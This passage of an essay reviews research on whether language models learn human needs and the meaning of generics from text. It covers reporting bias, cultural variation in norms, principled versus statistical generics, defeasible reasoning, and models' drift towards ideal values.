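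To break the tie, a learner can look at what is written about people who go without something. Somebody who has eaten very little fibre may complain of constipation, then get better after eating more beans and wholemeal bread on a doctor's advice. Somebody who drinks five glasses of water a day usually has no symptoms to report.

Writing about harm has its own reporting bias, but this bias can help. Imagine 1,000 people who eat little fibre and 1,000 who drink fewer than eight glasses of water. Suppose that 400 of the first group come to harm and that 20 of the second do, for example because they work in the heat. Suppose also that half of the people who come to harm write about it, but only one in a hundred of those who don't. (These numbers are invented too.)

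| Group | Reports of harm | Reports of no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Little fibre | 400 × 0.5 = 200 | 600 × 0.01 = 6 |
| Fewer than eight glasses | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 980 × 0.01 = about 10 |

The reports exaggerate the danger in both groups. Only 2 per cent of the water group came to harm, but half of its reports describe harm. Even so, the groups still differ, because reports of harm outnumber reports of no harm by more than thirty to one in the fibre group. A learner can tell the two claims apart as long as writers exaggerate both by about the same amount.

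Healthy people have no reason to write about the need to shift position. But nurses regularly turn patients who can't turn themselves, and their manuals explain that constant pressure cuts off the blood supply to the skin. People with spinal injuries learn to lift or lean their weight off a wheelchair seat, because they may no longer feel the discomfort that makes other people fidget. Manufacturers sell mattresses that move the pressure from one part of the body to another. A learner could work out the need from text about any of these, even if no sentence in its corpus stated it.

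Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for indirect evidence. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. In 2012, Gordon and Schubert used simple patterns in text to learn how often people do ordinary things.

By themselves, though, such sentences show only what is usual. "I hadn't checked my phone in days" is as natural as "I hadn't slept in days" and implies a habit in the same way. But in the text that follows, somebody who hasn't slept makes mistakes at work and falls asleep at the wheel, while somebody who hasn't checked her phone has missed some messages and may say she enjoyed the rest.

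A model has to handle negation to learn from these passages, because they describe deprivation through what people don't have or don't do. Early models did badly at this. Shwartz and Choi tested several of them on cause and effect, then added sentences of the form "this happened, yet surprisingly that did not", which usually made the models less accurate. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes didn't water. It had apparently linked onions with tears but missed the effect of "not".

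Harm followed by a remedy doesn't prove a need either. Heavy coffee drinkers often get headaches when they stop, and a cup of coffee makes the headaches go away. Some people become anxious without their phones and calm down when they get them back. To avoid counting coffee and phones as human needs, a learner has to look at people who never had them. People who have never drunk coffee don't get headaches from the lack of it, and people lived for thousands of years without phones. But a child like Ana, whom nobody talks or signs to, misses out on language even if she doesn't know what she is missing.

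Sentences about going without something therefore have to fit with other sentences. Those about fibre connect with what the gut does and why a change of diet helps, and those about shifting position connect with blood flow, discomfort and the work of nurses. If natural-historical judgments form a system, as Thompson argues, these connections are better evidence of a need than any number of repetitions of one sentence, and they also explain why the need exists. No similar connections explain why everybody should need eight glasses of water rather than six or nine.

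### When an error has a system of its own

False beliefs can have supporting sentences too. Suppose 400 of the people who drink fewer than eight glasses get headaches from other causes, and half of them write that they must have been short of water. People who already believe the rule use it to explain how they feel, so there are now 200 reports of harm and 6 of no harm, and the rule is again tied with the one about fibre.

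A learner could look for people who drink eight glasses of water a day and still get just as many headaches. But few of them will write about it, because they have no reason to connect their headaches with water.

A more serious example is *Sex in Education* (1873), in which the Boston doctor Edward Clarke argued that girls needed regular rest from study during their periods. He thought that a growing girl's body had a limited supply of energy, and that hard study drew it away from her reproductive organs. He described young women who had studied as boys did and had become ill.

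His claim met the previous test, with reports of harm, a remedy, and a theory about the body that connected the two. Teachers and parents who accepted the theory could add more cases, since some students are ill at any given time and their studies would now seem to be the reason. A woman who graduated in good health didn't have to count against the claim, because a believer could call her an exception or say the damage would show later.

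Girls in factories were contrary evidence, since they worked long hours without any such rest. Clarke had considered them and answered, in part, that their work put less strain on the brain. Answers of this kind keep false systems going, although defenders of true theories also explain away apparent exceptions. A few years later the New York doctor Mary Putnam Jacobi asked women about their health, took physical measurements and found no basis for a general rule of rest.

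A model trained on today's text would probably contradict Clarke's claim, but it might do so only because later writers rejected it. A harder test would be to train a model only on medical writing from before 1875 and ask it what girls need. If it repeated Clarke's claim, it would have learned a coherent set of beliefs that was still wrong about the human life form. If its answers cast doubt on the claim, researchers could check whether they reflected real evidence, such as the factory girls, or whether the model gave uncertain answers to every question.

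Gordon and Van Durme recommend giving more weight to a claim that appears in different kinds of sentence, since people copy the same words from one another. This would help with the eight-glasses claim, which spread mostly as a slogan, but less with Clarke's theory, which readers could state in their own words and find their own examples for. Independent evidence has to come from people who would have noticed if the claim were false. A wheelchair maker whose cushions didn't relieve pressure would soon hear from customers with sores, but a doctor who ordered a healthy student to rest would see her stay healthy and attribute it to the advice.

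### Claims from a few societies

A claim may also seem to hold for all humans because most of its supporters live in similar places. "A teenager needs a room of her own" sounds reasonable to many British and American parents. They can cite privacy, quiet for homework, and quarrels that ended when the children had separate rooms. But in much of the world children share rooms and often beds, and many grow up well. Some privacy may be a human need, and a separate room is one way to meet it in societies with large houses.

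To recognise this, a model has to know how much societies differ. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested this with social norms. In a survey, more than 25,000 people from 90 societies had rated how appropriate various actions were in various situations, such as laughing or kissing at a funeral or a party. The study had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate each society's average ratings.

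All four models understated the differences between societies, which were on average less than half as large in their estimates as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Asking in local languages helped a little, but no model recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

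The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences that involve something vulgar. If so, this is another example of reporting bias. A traveller will mention that people stared when she kissed her husband in the street, but she may not notice that they would also have disapproved of her reading a newspaper.

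When asked about no particular society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But in the actual survey data, between 3 and 23 other societies were closer to these default answers than the United States was. The default seems to reflect the models' own picture of American life rather than Americans' actual answers, and a question about what "people" find acceptable may get an answer based on that picture.

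These findings are limited because the study was about social norms rather than needs. Most of the people surveyed were also students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. The models may know more about cultural differences than the questions brought out.

Among claims about human needs, the likely effect is on those that mix a real need with a local custom, such as the claim that teenagers need their own rooms. The best evidence that the custom isn't a need comes from people who have always lived without it. Many of them live in societies that appear less often in English text, and those who do write have little reason to mention its absence. A girl who has always shared a room with two sisters could show that teenagers don't need their own rooms, but in an account of her childhood she might never mention where she slept.

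## Whether models separate what holds of a kind as such from what is common

Aeroplanes have wings and passengers, but people accept "because they are aeroplanes" as a reason for the wings much more readily than for the passengers. A language model might show the same preference because it has learned what belongs to an aeroplane, or just because wings are more common, since an aeroplane parked overnight still has wings but no passengers. Hu and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these explanations.

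They used human ratings as the benchmark for the models. Each of the 84 raters judged 26 sentences on each of four questions, so about ten people answered each question about each of the 208 generics. Raters rated the generics for truth with and without the "because" clause. They also estimated prevalence ("Think of airplanes, how likely are they to have seatbelts?") and cue validity, which is how well a property identifies the kind. For example, wings are a fairly poor cue to aeroplanes because birds have them too.

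The researchers then used the ratings to predict whether a property was principled or statistical. In simplified form, the regression is

property type = a + b × truth rating + c × prevalence rating

where b measures what the truth rating adds when prevalence is held fixed. If people accepted the "because" sentences only when a property was very common, b would be close to zero. In fact it was large, and leaving prevalence out of the equation made it hardly any larger.

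### Eight models

Six of the models date from 2018 and 2019: BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT and GPT-2. They can't reliably answer questions, so Hu and colleagues compared embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words and phrases. They took the similarity between the embedding of "airplanes" and the embedding of "have wings" as the model's truth rating. If one pictures the two lists as arrows u and v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

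similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Even these models gave higher scores to common properties, such as kangaroos having pouches, than to rarer ones, such as birds being kept in cages. This is close to repeating true sentences, the easiest of the four abilities, although none of these sentences states a need. All six models also gave higher scores to principled properties than to statistical ones, but this difference largely disappeared after accounting for prevalence, so the scores mostly reflected how common a property was. Only the difference for ALBERT, the smallest model, stayed slightly above zero.

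GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can answer questions, so the researchers had them rate the "because" sentences from −3 to 3, as people had. Each model rated each sentence 15 times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. With prevalence held fixed, GPT-3.5's ratings barely predicted which properties were principled (t = 2.05), while GPT-4's ratings predicted this strongly (t = 5.18). A t value is the estimate of b divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

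Hu and colleagues also compared models with people on individual kinds, such as dogs, trampolines and trumpets. Among the older models, the correlations ranged from 0.21 for BERT to 0.28 for DistilBERT. They were higher for GPT-3.5, at 0.49, and GPT-4, at 0.61. GPT-4's ratings therefore account for about 37 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Even an ideal model would not reach a correlation of 1, because each human average comes from about ten raters and so contains some noise.

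### Did GPT-4 learn it from language alone?

Prasada and others argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association, because principled and statistical generics have the same grammar. On their view, the mind must already be equipped to make it. Hu and colleagues present GPT-4 as an "in-principle proof" that a learner can acquire the distinction from language alone. That is a bold conclusion to draw from one model, and GPT-4's success has several other possible explanations.

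The change of method explains some of the contrast with the older models, which never received a sentence with "because" in it. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish "aeroplanes have wings" from "winged things are aeroplanes", which people would rate very differently. BERT may have represented more of the distinction than this measure could detect. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is better evidence of progress, because both models were tested with the same question.

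GPT-4 had also learned from more than a corpus. OpenAI had post-trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on people's ratings of their answers, and people presumably prefer answers that give good reasons. This could have made GPT-4 stricter about the word "because". Hu and colleagues didn't put the questions to a version of either model without this post-training. OpenAI also introduced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images, so it may have learned about aeroplanes from images as well as text.

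The corpus may even have contained an explanation of the distinction. Psychologists have been writing about principled connections since 2006, and their papers describe the "because" test in plain English. A model that learned the distinction from those papers would have learned it from text. But children learn without those papers, so the model's success wouldn't show that ordinary talk about dogs and aeroplanes is enough.

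The equation also controls for prevalence only partly, because each prevalence figure is an average of about ten guesses and is therefore noisy. If GPT-4 had better information about prevalence than the raters did, that information could account for some of its apparent grasp of principled connections. It probably doesn't account for all of GPT-4's success, since GPT-3.5 presumably had much the same information and barely passed.

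The regression also omits how often people mention each property, which is a bigger gap. Children's books constantly mention that kangaroos have pouches, and this might raise a model's rating even if the model had learned nothing about what belongs to a kangaroo. Recovery requires a model to succeed without relying on either prevalence or frequency of mention, but the test GPT-4 passed controlled only for prevalence.

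It is also unclear how much of the result concerns people, because Hu and colleagues say their generics cover objects, people and animals but don't report how many there are of each. Their one example about people is "professors are absent-minded", which concerns a profession that a person can leave. A model that handles generics about wings and passengers well might still do badly with those about friends and phones, because writing about people contains far more advice and stereotypes than writing about aeroplanes.

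### Ducks and radios

Models newer than GPT-4, which came out in 2023, have since been given a similar test. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports on twelve models that rated how characteristic various properties are of a kind, using seven types of generic from earlier work by Prasada and colleagues. Three of the types express principled connections: near-definitions, characteristic properties that most members have, and characteristic properties that only a minority have, such as laying eggs for ducks. The other four are statistical generics such as "cars have radios", striking ones such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", and two types of false generalisation, including "Canadians are right-handed".

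All twelve models rated the three principled types as more characteristic than the other four. Nine of them ranked all seven types in the same order as people did. This is a clear improvement on the six older models in the earlier experiment, though the two studies didn't use the same questions.

The hardest comparison is between properties like egg-laying in ducks and properties like radios in cars. Most cars have radios, but only a minority of ducks lay eggs, so a model that went by prevalence would rate radios as more characteristic. Seven of the twelve models rated properties like egg-laying higher, so prevalence can't explain their ratings. This is stronger evidence than the regression on GPT-4, which had to remove the effect of prevalence statistically.

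How often writers mention a property could still explain the models' ratings. People often write about ducks' eggs but rarely write that a car has a radio. They also write a great deal about mosquitoes and malaria, and several of the seven models rated striking properties such as carrying malaria as characteristic, though Prasada and colleagues did not. Those models may have been responding to whatever writers most often associate with a kind. This explanation is less convincing for any model that rated egg-laying high and malaria low.

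A better pair of properties might be dogs having tails and dogs having owners. Most dogs have both, and people often write about both, but only the tail belongs to the dog as a kind of animal. Some models can set prevalence aside, but neither study shows that they can also set frequency of mention aside, so until they pass tests like this, they have shown at most half of the second ability.

Another weakness of the smaller models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, was that they rated most generics as mildly striking, however common the property was. Larger models and those trained to reason rated common properties as clearly unremarkable. A learner that can't tell which facts people find remarkable will have trouble correcting for how this affects what they write.

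### Measuring surprise instead of asking

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues measured surprisal without asking the models for ratings, so their method also works on base models. A token's surprisal is the same quantity as its loss in pretraining, and it is low when the model gave the token a high probability.

Their measure, p-acceptability, finds the quantifier that makes the rest of a sentence easiest to predict. To apply it to "tigers have stripes", they put "all", "most", "some" or nothing in front of the sentence and calculate the average surprisal of the tokens after the verb:

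H = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens after the verb. The version with the lowest H wins. These probabilities are invented:

| Beginning of the sentence | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| All tigers have | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Tigers have | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Most tigers have | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Some tigers have | 0.04 | 3.22 |

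In this example, "all" scores best. "Some" scores poorly because a writer who begins with "some tigers have" is usually about to mention something that other tigers lack. The measure therefore depends on how people choose their words as well as on how many tigers have stripes.

The researchers tested the measure on ConGen, the collection that includes the sentences about yellow potatoes and swimmers. Of its 2,873 sentences, 970 were generics and the rest began with "all", "most" or "some". For each type of sentence, the writer's original version ranked first most often. When the original had "some", the version with "most" often ranked first instead, but the version with "all" rarely did, as one would expect from a measure that responds to quantity. The surprisal of the whole sentence, by contrast, did not distinguish the quantifiers.

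Accuracy on generics also rose by about 20 per cent when the researchers added the preceding 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, while text from an unrelated document made no difference. Accuracy rose less for sentences with an explicit quantifier. This fits Sterken's view that a generic's meaning depends on its context, and suggests that a model can use context somewhat as a reader does.

The most useful result for separating the effects of pretraining and post-training comes from Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues. They collected 504 stereotypes about real and invented groups and tested the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them before and after instruction tuning. In the base model, "all" usually fitted negative stereotypes best, and "most" fitted positive ones. Tuning shifted negative stereotypes about real groups from "all" towards "some". But for invented groups, as in "craguils are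 murderers", "all" often still fitted best after tuning.

Tuning had apparently affected the model's predictions about groups that people already worry about more than its handling of negative generics in general. In an experiment on needs, a tuned model might likewise give careful answers about friendship and loneliness, which its developers had considered, and much cruder ones about an unfamiliar need. Comparing the model before and after tuning would detect this only if some of the items covered unfamiliar needs.

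P-acceptability can't identify needs by itself, because it measures how widely a property seems to apply. "All" should fit both "humans need sleep" and "humans have belly buttons", but nobody needs a belly button after birth. Surprisal could still be useful if researchers measured it on other words. For example, they could give a base model descriptions of a three-legged cow and a square plate, and compare the surprisal of "something is wrong with it" after each. The work on ConGen doesn't include such a comparison.

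### From word probabilities to meaning

In *Generics are not quantificational*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026) used language models to address the dispute about what generics mean, comparing thousands of naturally occurring generics with sentences that contain quantifiers. The models' probabilities reflected many known facts about the meanings of quantifiers, as well as differences in how people use generics and the corresponding quantified sentences. The researchers take this as evidence that generics don't express quantities, even implicitly. If they are right, most accounts that rely on Gen, the unspoken "generally", face a serious problem.

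If a method recovers what linguists already know about "all" and "some", that is some reason to trust it on a disputed case. And if "ravens are black" contained a hidden "most", one might expect the sentence to appear in much the same contexts as "most ravens are black".

But words with nearly the same meaning can occur in different contexts. "Physician", for example, appears more often in formal writing than "doctor". Speakers may also choose "most ravens" for reasons that have little to do with how many ravens are black, such as to answer a question about numbers or to show that they know about the exceptions. So even if generics contain a hidden quantifier, they could be distributed differently from sentences with an explicit one. To infer a difference in meaning from a difference in distribution, one has to rule out such explanations.

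A defender of Gen would not expect it to behave like "most" either. Nickel's version is about normal members of a kind, and others compare Gen to adverbs such as "usually". The ConGen paper admitted that the quantity in a generic might be closer to such adverbs than to the determiners it tested. Evidence that generics differ from sentences with "all", "most" and "some" counts more against a Gen that means one of those words than against a Gen with a meaning that no English determiner has.

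The conclusion would fit Thompson's view that natural-historical judgments are not about numbers. But the conclusion covers all generics, including "swimmers have long torsos", which states no natural norm. A learner that knew generics don't state quantities would still have to find out which ones describe a life form.

### What models infer when there are exceptions

A learner needs to tell principled connections from statistical ones. It also needs a third ability, which is to draw the right conclusions from these connections, especially about members of a kind that lack the property. Researchers have studied exceptions in experiments on generics for some time, though usually with a different aim.

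People sometimes accept "all ducks lay eggs" because "ducks lay eggs" sounds true. In earlier experiments by Leslie and others, participants did this in about half of trials, and in nearly a fifth even when they had just agreed that male ducks don't lay eggs. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues looked for the same mistake in GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (2024). They asked the models for the five best words to fill a gap in front of each of more than 10,000 generics about animals, and counted how often "all" or "every" was among them.

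Every model made the mistake, some rarely and others on most of the generics. Adding an exception to the question, such as penguins for "birds can fly", made GPT-4 much less likely to suggest "all" or "every", but made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more likely to.

GPT-4 also offered longer phrases that fitted the exceptions, including "only female" and "only fertile". Thompson's rule for combining statements about a kind needs the same distinctions, so GPT-4 had at least some of the right categories, though its suggestions don't show that it could apply them consistently.

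A second test used invented animals. The models read that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, and had to answer whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. GPT-4 answered yes to 98.5 per cent of such questions and GPT-3.5 to 88.5 per cent. When Allaway and colleagues added that some sheep have had their horns removed for safety, the share of yes answers to such questions fell to 72.7 per cent for GPT-4 and 11.6 per cent for GPT-3.5.

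These figures are hard to interpret. A generic allows exceptions, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow in either case, and GPT-3.5's change of answer could count as an improvement. But if a farmer has removed one sheep's horns, that is a reason to be less sure that this particular Yeb has horns, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether sheep grow them. The test asked only about the Yeb, so it can't show whether the models distinguished questions about the individual from questions about the kind. This matters for studying needs, because a city full of neglected children shouldn't change a model's answer about whether children need attention.

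Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran a larger test with a better question. They asked 28 models whether a conclusion follows "defeasibly", meaning that it is reasonable for now but might have to be dropped in light of new information. For example, "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support the conclusion that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The researchers tested 20 patterns of this kind and scored the answers against logic experts' judgments.

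On the patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5 per cent right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96 per cent and an early GPT-4 93.5 per cent, where chance was 50. Seven models performed near chance and three well below it. Nonsense words such as "zarpies" made little difference to the overall pattern of answers, so the answers seem to have depended on the form of the argument rather than on knowledge about birds.

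One of the patterns comes close to reasoning about a life form. If dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog, then Fido is probably still hairy. A learner has to make this sort of inference about people all the time, for example that a person who can't see still needs company, because nearly everybody lacks something that belongs to the human form.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering often lowered their accuracy. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75 per cent, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, but two Llama 2 models and a model called Yi account for more than half of the total fall. The other 15 lost under 6 points on average. Four of the 18 improved, including both versions of GPT-4o. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length.

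When Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the reasoning of three models, they found that some wrong answers treated a generic as a claim about all members of a kind, so that one exception refuted it. Others rejected an acceptable generic because it might not hold of enough members. Thompson rejects both readings for statements in natural history. The models moved towards these readings when spelling out what the generic meant. A person who knows that bobcats breed in spring might do the same when trying to explain what that means.

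A comparison of three wordings suggests that the confusion was common. For the simplest pattern, the models agreed on average 80.5 per cent of the time that one may defeasibly infer that Chuck the cat is cute from "cats are cute". When asked whether this follows deductively, which it doesn't, they said yes about 75 per cent of the time on average. The average was about the same when the premise was "all cats are cute", from which the conclusion does follow. Some models may simply have tended to say yes, as the researchers point out, but that wouldn't be reassuring either.

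### The inference nobody tested

Even a perfect score on these 20 patterns would not show that a model has the third ability, because the patterns test only what to expect of an individual. In one of them, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety doesn't fly. The right response is to stop expecting Tweety to fly. The test doesn't cover Thompson's rule, under which a bird of a flying kind that can't fly is defective in that respect.

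The benchmark's purpose also doesn't require distinguishing generics that support this further step from those that don't. One of its examples, "adults have driving licences", supports predictions in the same way as "dogs have a tail". But lacking a licence, unlike lacking a tail, is not a defect, and a model could get both predictions right without any grasp of this difference.

Researchers could easily add the missing step. After a model had withdrawn its prediction about Tweety or about an adult called Mary, they could ask whether that individual lacked something a member of the kind should have. They could then vary how common the trait is, by saying that a disease had left most birds in the region unable to fly, or that nearly everybody in Mary's town had a driving licence. Neither fact should change the model's answer. To cover needs, the questions would also have to include cases like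 Ana's, where the individual is sound and the fault lies in her circumstances.

Models that can draw default conclusions about zarpies might well pass such a test. The seven models that rated egg-laying above radios seem especially good candidates. But a model that can rate connections and draw default conclusions separately may still be unable to combine the two.

### When the experts disagree with the public

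The fourth ability is to answer correctly where the text is wrong. Hu and colleagues scored models by their agreement with ordinary people, but that method can't detect this ability. To test for it, researchers need a subject that some people understand better than others.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) took 18 conclusions from recent articles in psychology and medicine, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and asked readers how widely each applied, from only the people studied to all people. Some readers saw a generic version, and others saw a past-tense or hedged one. The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

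Laypeople thought the generics applied more widely and were more credible than most of the scientists did. The models' ratings were higher still, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would interpret the generics most broadly. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52 per cent of its answers, while 6 per cent of human participants did.

High ratings can be justified. There is a great deal of evidence about statins, for example, and a model may have drawn on it. That defence is weaker for some of the psychology findings, such as the one that people are less likely to cooperate with partners who signal status. The experts had reason to be careful with such claims, because they know from their work how often a result from one group of participants fails to hold in another. On this evidence, where the experts and the other readers disagreed,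 the models' ratings were not closer to the experts'. The study wasn't about needs, and its experts may have been too cautious, so it is only weak evidence against the fourth ability. But it is one of the few experiments here with many sentences about people.

This tendency could also affect what later models learn. Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that many widely used models overstated the scope of scientific conclusions in their summaries, and that newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. Suppose forty lonely students in one city felt better after joining a choir. A model might summarise this as "singing with others relieves loneliness", and a magazine might then tell its readers that people need to sing together. A later model trained on the magazine would be trained on a sentence that has the same form as "people need sleep" and doesn't mention the forty students.

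## Averages and ideals in models' answers about people

Bear and Knobe found in *Normality* (2017) that people's answers to "What is a normal amount of television to watch?" are partly about how much people should watch, although the question seems to be about how much they do watch.

Bear and Knobe chose 20 quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, and asked 92 people about them online. About a third of the participants guessed the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave a normal amount. For daily television, participants put the average at four hours and the normal amount at about three. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities.

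Their other studies found the same mixture in how people use adjectives such as "large" and in which examples of a category they find typical. So a writer who says a man watches a large amount of television is probably comparing him with an amount below the average. Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn't Normal*, argued that people ordinarily prefer a notion of the normal that includes values, which makes it surprising how often scientists use the plain statistical average. If he is right, a learner will find purely statistical averages mainly in statistics and research, and a blend of facts and ideals in most other writing.

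In 2020 Bear and other colleagues found something similar when they asked people for the number that came to mind. People thought the average person slept 6.69 hours a night and that 7.84 would be ideal, and the number that came to mind was 7.32. For 28 of 39 such questions, that number was on the ideal side of the average.

They also ran an experiment with an invented activity, "flubbing", and 1,200 participants. The formula that best fitted the answers multiplies how common an amount is by how good it is:

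chance that an amount comes to mind ∝ share of people with that amount × e^(value of the amount)

Suppose that equal numbers of people watch two, three and four hours of television, and that these amounts have values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The weights are then 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and the average amount that comes to mind is about 2.7 hours, although people watch three on average.

### An invented hobby

Language models could pick up this habit from people's writing. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they had. The first test used an invented hobby, "glubbing", so that nothing in the training text could interfere.

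The prompt listed the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number had a grade from A+ to D-. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and the longest hours got the best grades. In another, doctors warned against it and the shortest hours got the best grades. In a control version, hours near the mean got the best grades. The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours and, separately, to report the average. They ran each version 100 times.

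| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Short | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly each time, but the numbers it picked shifted towards those with good grades. They didn't shift significantly when the grades were random or missing. Asking GPT-4 to make its sample follow the distribution reduced the downward shift but didn't remove it.

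Some other models behaved differently. When the best grades went to short hours, for example, Mixtral picked numbers that averaged 46.9, slightly above the average it reported and so further from the ideal.

This is good evidence that an ideal can affect GPT-4's answer without changing its estimate of the average. But the prompt supplied the ideal through the doctors' advice and the grades, so the experiment can't show whether a model can find a standard in ordinary text or can identify what makes something good for people.

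### Does the drift appear with real quantities?

For real quantities, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Sivaprasad and colleagues chose 500 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day and trees planted in a year, and asked the model for the average, the ideal and a sample in separate conversations. The sample question for television was "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?"

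They defined drift so that it is positive when the sample S lies on the same side of the average A as the ideal I:

drift = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. Dividing the drift by the distance between the average (A) and the ideal (I) makes different quantities comparable. In the human answers about television, A was 3.38 hours, I was 1.63 and the sample (S) was 2.87. The sample had therefore drifted 0.51 hours from the average towards the ideal, which is 29 per cent of the 1.75 hours between them.

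GPT-4's sample lay on the ideal side of its average for 304 of the 444 quantities the researchers could score, or 68 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They tested 15 models, including five Llama models before and after post-training. The table gives the share of quantities for which each of these drifted towards the ideal.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
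|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

Drift was more common in larger models and in post-trained ones. The largest base model drifted in 73 per cent of cases, so post-training can't be the only cause. A web summary of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists the origin of the ideals as an open question.

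If these percentages measure a pull towards ideals, they are some evidence that pretraining teaches norms as well as frequencies. But if a model's answers are steadier, they will also fall on one side of its average more consistently, even if the pull is no stronger. This could explain some of the rise in the percentages with model size.

Averages cause a further problem when a few people have very high values. Suppose that five people tell 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 lies in a week. The average is 4 and the ideal is presumably 0. Someone who picked one of these numbers at random would land on the ideal side of the average four times out of five, even without considering honesty. The glubbing numbers avoid this problem because they were symmetrically distributed, but many real quantities aren't.

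### A diet of 3.7 calories

The most serious doubt comes from a smaller run in which the researchers asked GPT-4 36 of these questions to compare it with people. GPT-4 gave 2,400 calories as the average daily intake and 2,000 as the ideal, but its sample was 3.7, which is too few calories to live on. Under the formula, this counts as a drift of 2,396.3 calories towards the ideal, about six times the distance between the average and the ideal.

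Most of the other samples were also close to 3, whatever the unit. GPT-4's sample was 3.2 for hours of sleep, 3.6 for daily phone checks and 3.35 for the percentage of pupils who are bullied. In a repeat with the randomness set to zero, all 40 samples were between 2 and 4. The prompts listed for these samples were bare phrases such as "number of calories for a person to consume in a day", so GPT-4 may not have treated them as requests for a realistic figure.

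GPT-4 also gave an ideal of 0 for 19 of the 36 quantities, including lies, parking tickets and computer crashes. When the ideal is 0 and the average is 20, an answer of 3 counts as drift towards the ideal. A program that answered "3" to all 36 questions would be on the ideal side of GPT-4's averages 26 times, compared with 24 times for GPT-4's own samples.

The paper's 2025 manuscript still contains these answers. The run with 500 quantities used full questions and may have avoided the problem, but readers can't check because the manuscript gives only totals for that run.

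A better test would look only at quantities whose ideal is above the average, because small default numbers and a few very high values would both push samples away from those ideals. The run with 36 quantities included six of these: exercise, fruit and vegetables, sleep, coffee, laundry and carbohydrates. The sample moved towards the ideal only for coffee and laundry, where an answer of 3 would have moved it that way too. So GPT-4's drift towards the ideal is convincing for glubbing, but much less certain for things that people actually do.

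### Do models and people have different ideals?

Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the models' ideals often differ from people's. Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.02 between the drift in GPT-4's answers and the drift in people's. But they calculated this correlation from the samples near 3, so it provides little evidence about values.

People and GPT-4 answered 35 of the same questions, and on 30 of them their answers agreed on whether the ideal was above or below the average. Both put the ideal above the average for sleep and exercise, for example, and below it for lies and parking tickets.

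GPT-4's ideals were stricter, however. It gave 0 as the ideal percentage of high-school students who drink underage, while people's answers averaged 13.71. This gap is partly a result of averaging. If nine people answer 0 and one answers 50, their average is 5, although nine of the ten gave the same answer as the model.

### What an ideal amount can mean

GPT-4's ideals wouldn't be a list of human needs even if they matched people's perfectly. With the randomness turned down, GPT-4 gave 130 as the ideal number of servings of carbohydrates in a day. The recommended daily allowance for adults in the United States is 130 grams, so GPT-4 had apparently reproduced a health guideline with the wrong unit.

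Other ideals come from morality or good manners. The averages and ideals in the table below are GPT-4's, and the last column shows who is usually worse off when somebody misses the ideal.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Who is usually worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | The person who sleeps too little |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | Other taxpayers |
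| Times a driver honks in a week | 3.73 | 0 | Other people on the road |
| Car washes in a year | 12.02 | 12.00 | Hardly anyone |

Only the first row obviously concerns a need. Foot would add that a person who cheats lacks justice and so has a natural defect. GPT-4's answer of zero is not evidence for her view, because a model could get that number from tax law or ordinary moral opinion.

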